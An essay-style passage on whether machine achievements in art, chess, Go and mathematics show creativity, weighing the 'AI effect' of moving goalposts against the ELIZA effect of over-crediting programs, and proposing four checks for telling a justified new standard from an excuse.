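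Hofstadter thought it would be cowardly to dismiss EMI as trivial. In his gloomier moods he thought it might mean that Chopin, music, or the human mind was much shallower than he had believed. Even the first would have been a great loss to him, because he could no longer trust that the music he loved must have come from someone who felt deeply. By 2023 he had seen machines translate languages and write poetry. In the interview transcribed in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on Deep Learning and AI*, he said that his core beliefs were collapsing and that the mind was perhaps less mysterious than he had imagined.

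Hofstadter's conclusions are hard to explain as wishful thinking, since he found them so painful. His case also shows the problem with always treating a raised standard as a correction. When a machine does something that seemed to require depth, either the task needs less depth than people thought or the machine has more. Anyone who always concludes that the task needs less will eventually credit humans with a depth that makes no difference to anything they do.

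### Why a biased judge may still be right

It is tempting to argue that critics have always moved the goalposts, that they are doing it again, and that machines must therefore be creative. But a winemaker who dreads losing to a neighbour may still be right that the neighbour's bottle is corked. The winemaker's bias is a reason to taste the wine, not to give it the prize. If the AI effect proved that machines have whatever ability people stop crediting them with, it would prove that pocket calculators are intelligent. (Companies that sell models have a bias too, in the other direction.)

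Critics have so often been wrong about what machines would never do that the next such forecast deserves suspicion. But the claim that creativity requires an agent isn't a forecast, so their record doesn't refute it.

Critics have a bad argument too, which is that whatever a machine does is only computation. Weizenbaum (1966) wrote in *ELIZA*, a paper about a conversation program, "It is said that to explain is to explain away". He observed that once people learn how a program works, they think "I could have written that" and move it from the shelf marked "intelligent" to the one for curios. Turing had already noted, in a 1948 report that Gonçalves quotes, that one person may consider a machine intelligent and another may not, because the second has found out its rules.

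McDermott (1997) replies in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* that any explanation of intelligence must break it down into steps that aren't intelligent themselves, or it would explain nothing. Suppose that a grandmaster's skill comes mostly from comparing the board with 10,000 remembered positions. The right one simply occurs to the grandmaster, and we call that insight. When a computer makes the same comparisons, we can see each step. If mindless steps meant that the computer wasn't intelligent, the grandmaster wouldn't count as intelligent either, once somebody worked out how the grandmaster's brain did it.

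A critic therefore has to say what is wrong with a particular computation. McDermott himself complained that Deep Blue was too narrow, since it could win a game but not recognise a chess piece or discuss the game afterwards. That objection doesn't depend on what the machine is made of. Gelernter answered that the brain may be a machine too, but it can create an "I" and computers can't. This is a claim about consciousness, and calling the program "only computation" adds nothing to it. McDermott also used Hofstadter's comparison with flying, but for the opposite purpose. He wrote that denying that Deep Blue thinks about chess is like denying that an aeroplane flies because it doesn't flap its wings.

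### The opposite mistake

The ELIZA effect is the tendency to credit simple programs with understanding or feelings they don't have. It is named after Weizenbaum's ELIZA, which imitated a psychotherapist by looking for keywords and applying a template to the sentence around them. If someone typed "It seems that you hate me", one template found "you" and "me", kept the words between them and put a stock phrase in front, which gave "What makes you think I hate you". The template would have worked as well with a made-up verb. When ELIZA found no keyword, it printed an empty remark or went back to something the person had typed earlier.

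Weizenbaum had his program play a therapist because a therapist who says "Tell me about boats" doesn't seem ignorant of boats. People assume the therapist has a reason for asking. He wrote that any knowledge and insight people attributed to the program was their own contribution to the conversation.

Joseph Weizenbaum expected people to be less impressed by ELIZA once he explained how it worked, but often they weren't. IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* reports that users still felt close to the program after his explanation. His secretary, who had seen him build it over many months, wanted him out of the room while she used it. So understanding a program doesn't always make people dismiss it, and they can still credit it with too much.

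Gonçalves calls the AI effect the "conceptual dual" of the ELIZA effect. Turing wanted ordinary people as judges in his test partly because he expected experts to explain a machine's intelligence away. But ordinary people can make the opposite mistake and credit a program with understanding it lacks, as Weizenbaum's secretary did with ELIZA. Current language models can do far more than ELIZA, so somebody who credits one with understanding is not necessarily repeating her mistake, though a sympathetic tone is still poor evidence of understanding.

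### Four checks on a new standard

Four questions help to tell a correction from an excuse:

1. Did anyone state the criterion before a machine met the old one?
2. Do the people who use it apply it to humans as well?
3. Does it predict anything, such as failure on new tasks?
4. Could any result satisfy it?

A criterion that fails one of these checks may still be right, because the checks test only whether people have a reason to hold it other than a machine's success.

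Chollet's own standard does well. He proposed in 2019 that intelligence is efficiency at acquiring new skills, given a system's prior knowledge and amount of practice. People meet this standard every time they learn a new game. It also predicts that a system whose skill comes from enormous practice will struggle when the task changes. OpenAI Five had practised the video game Dota 2 for the equivalent of 45,000 years and could beat top players, but within days of its release to the public, people who weren't champions had found reliable ways to beat it.

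A machine could satisfy the standard, and Chollet created a set of puzzles called ARC to test for it. *Evaluating mathematical merit* (Guo, 2026) reports that leading models scored about 90 to 93 per cent on the second version, compared with a human average of about 66. On the third version, which is interactive, they scored only about 8 to 30 against a human baseline of 100. These figures are from August, and stronger models have come out since. If the test was meant to measure adaptability, and the same kind of system fails as soon as it has to explore an unfamiliar setting, then the old test missed something and replacing it is a correction, even though it looks like moving the goalposts.

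The agency condition passes the first check in philosophy, where Berys Gaut argues for it using examples of spilled paint, oysters and trees. It does less well in psychology, where Mark Runco objected to the missing intention in 2023, after generative models had begun to meet the two requirements of the standard definition. Adding the condition may improve the definition, but the timing is suspicious. Philosophers who hold the condition do apply it to people, since they don't credit someone who knocks over paint with creativity.

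The results of the last two checks depend on what "agency" means. If it means pursuing a goal and revising one's work, then requiring agency predicts that systems without it will fail at long projects, and a system could meet the requirement by completing one. If agency requires consciousness, the requirement predicts nothing about the work, and nobody has a test that a machine could pass. Gelernter accepts this about minds in general, writing that whatever feats computers perform, "inside they will always be the same absolute zero". He could be right. But people who take this position can't use a model's bad poems as evidence for it, because they wouldn't have counted good poems as evidence against it.

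The charge of "only recombination" passes the first check because it is older than language models. Whether it passes the second depends on how large the recombined parts are. Its great advantage is that it predicts a model should fail where it has seen nothing similar to rearrange. The proofs of 2026 count heavily against the strongest version of the charge, but there is some evidence from Go for a weaker one. Guo cites controlled studies in which weak programs beat superhuman Go engines by exploiting a persistent blind spot, using strategies that people can understand. A strong human player would presumably see the danger, so the engines' skill seems to depend partly on positions resembling those they have practised. On the fourth check, a search of the training data can show that a model did not copy, but no output could show that it had drawn on a life of its own.

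Transformational creativity passes the first check as a description of the highest kind of creativity, because Margaret Boden described it long before language models existed. It fails the second check as a minimum requirement for creativity, because it would exclude most novelists and chemists. It passes the last two checks only if critics say in advance which rules they think a machine can't break.

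### Theorems and understanding

Mathematicians have been publicly revising their standards. In August 2026, Guo, of Renmin University of China, proposed that readers judge a paper's human contribution by subtracting everything that standard AI tools can reproduce, "even if a human happened to perform that component manually". The author would still get credit for choosing the problem, making a decisive observation, creating concepts, organising a theory and taking responsibility for the result.

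Giving credit only for work that current tools cannot do comes close to adopting Tesler's theorem as a policy. Suppose a paper contains a new definition and three lemmas, two of which current tools can prove. It earns credit for the definition and one lemma. If next year's tools can prove the third lemma, an identical paper will earn credit only for the definition, even though its author did the same thinking.

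The rule is a defensible way to assign credit among people. Doing long division by hand, for example, doesn't merit a research prize. Guo also applies the same baseline to every paper, so readers don't have to guess who secretly used AI. But the rule can't measure creativity, because anything a standard tool can do stops counting, so no such tool could ever satisfy it. Guo offers the rule only for judging people's contributions, so this objection applies to anyone who uses it to argue that machines aren't creative.

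In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician David Bessis (2026) would change what counts as an achievement. He considers Theorem 0.5, in an old preprint, his second-best result. Its proof takes only a few pages once the preliminaries are in place. The hard part was sensing that something like it must be true and finding the definitions that made it easy to express. Yet under the profession's unwritten code, as he describes it, definitions earned no points and the best jobs went to whoever proved the hardest theorems.

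Bessis takes his motto from William Thurston, who wrote in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that the measure of mathematicians' success is whether their work helps people to understand and think more clearly. The essay's date is evidence against the suspicion that mathematicians discovered the importance of understanding just as machines began to prove theorems. Thurston already had a machine-assisted proof to consider, because Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had used a massive computation to prove that four colours are enough for any map. Their proof was controversial, but Thurston thought that few people doubted the result and that they still wanted to understand why it was true. He compared this to printing out the first 10,000 primes and finding that the list wasn't what one had wanted.

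Thurston also applied the standard to himself. Early in his career he proved dramatic theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry, and within a couple of years other mathematicians were leaving the field. He thought good questions remained, and he blamed the departures partly on his papers, which were too hard to learn from, and partly on his belief that people only wanted answers.

As Thurston used it, the criterion passes the first two checks. Universities have a worse record, if Bessis is right about how they hire. A department that hired people for their theorems until machines could prove them, and only then began to cite Thurston's criterion, would fail the second check.

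Thurston also did not speak for the whole profession. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) notes that he was defending his own work, which Jaffe and Quinn had cited as an example of speculative mathematics. In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn praised his essay but thought it steered the discussion away from the need for reliable published proofs. In *As Thurston Says*, Hanna and Larvor contrast his essay with the views of equally distinguished mathematicians whose use of computers suggests a very different picture of mathematics.

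His standard implies that mathematicians should get more new ideas from a proof they can follow, such as that of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, than from the 17-million-line proof of the full hypothesis. People can check this over the next few years, though the comparison won't be perfect, because the full hypothesis is the stronger result and may be useful even to people who never look at its proof.

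A machine could also satisfy the standard by explaining a theorem so well that people understood it. It still would not be a mathematician under Thurston's half-playful definition, which covers only "those humans who advance human understanding of mathematics". Ng (2026), in *On proof and progress in mathematics in the age of generative LLMs*, openly proposes a similar redefinition, in which a mathematician is somebody who strives to understand human understanding of the subject. A profession can reasonably decide what its members are for, but that decision is not evidence about whether the system that proved a theorem was creative. A proof that nobody understands is just as new, though it may be less valuable by Thurston's measure and therefore less creative under the standard definition of creativity.
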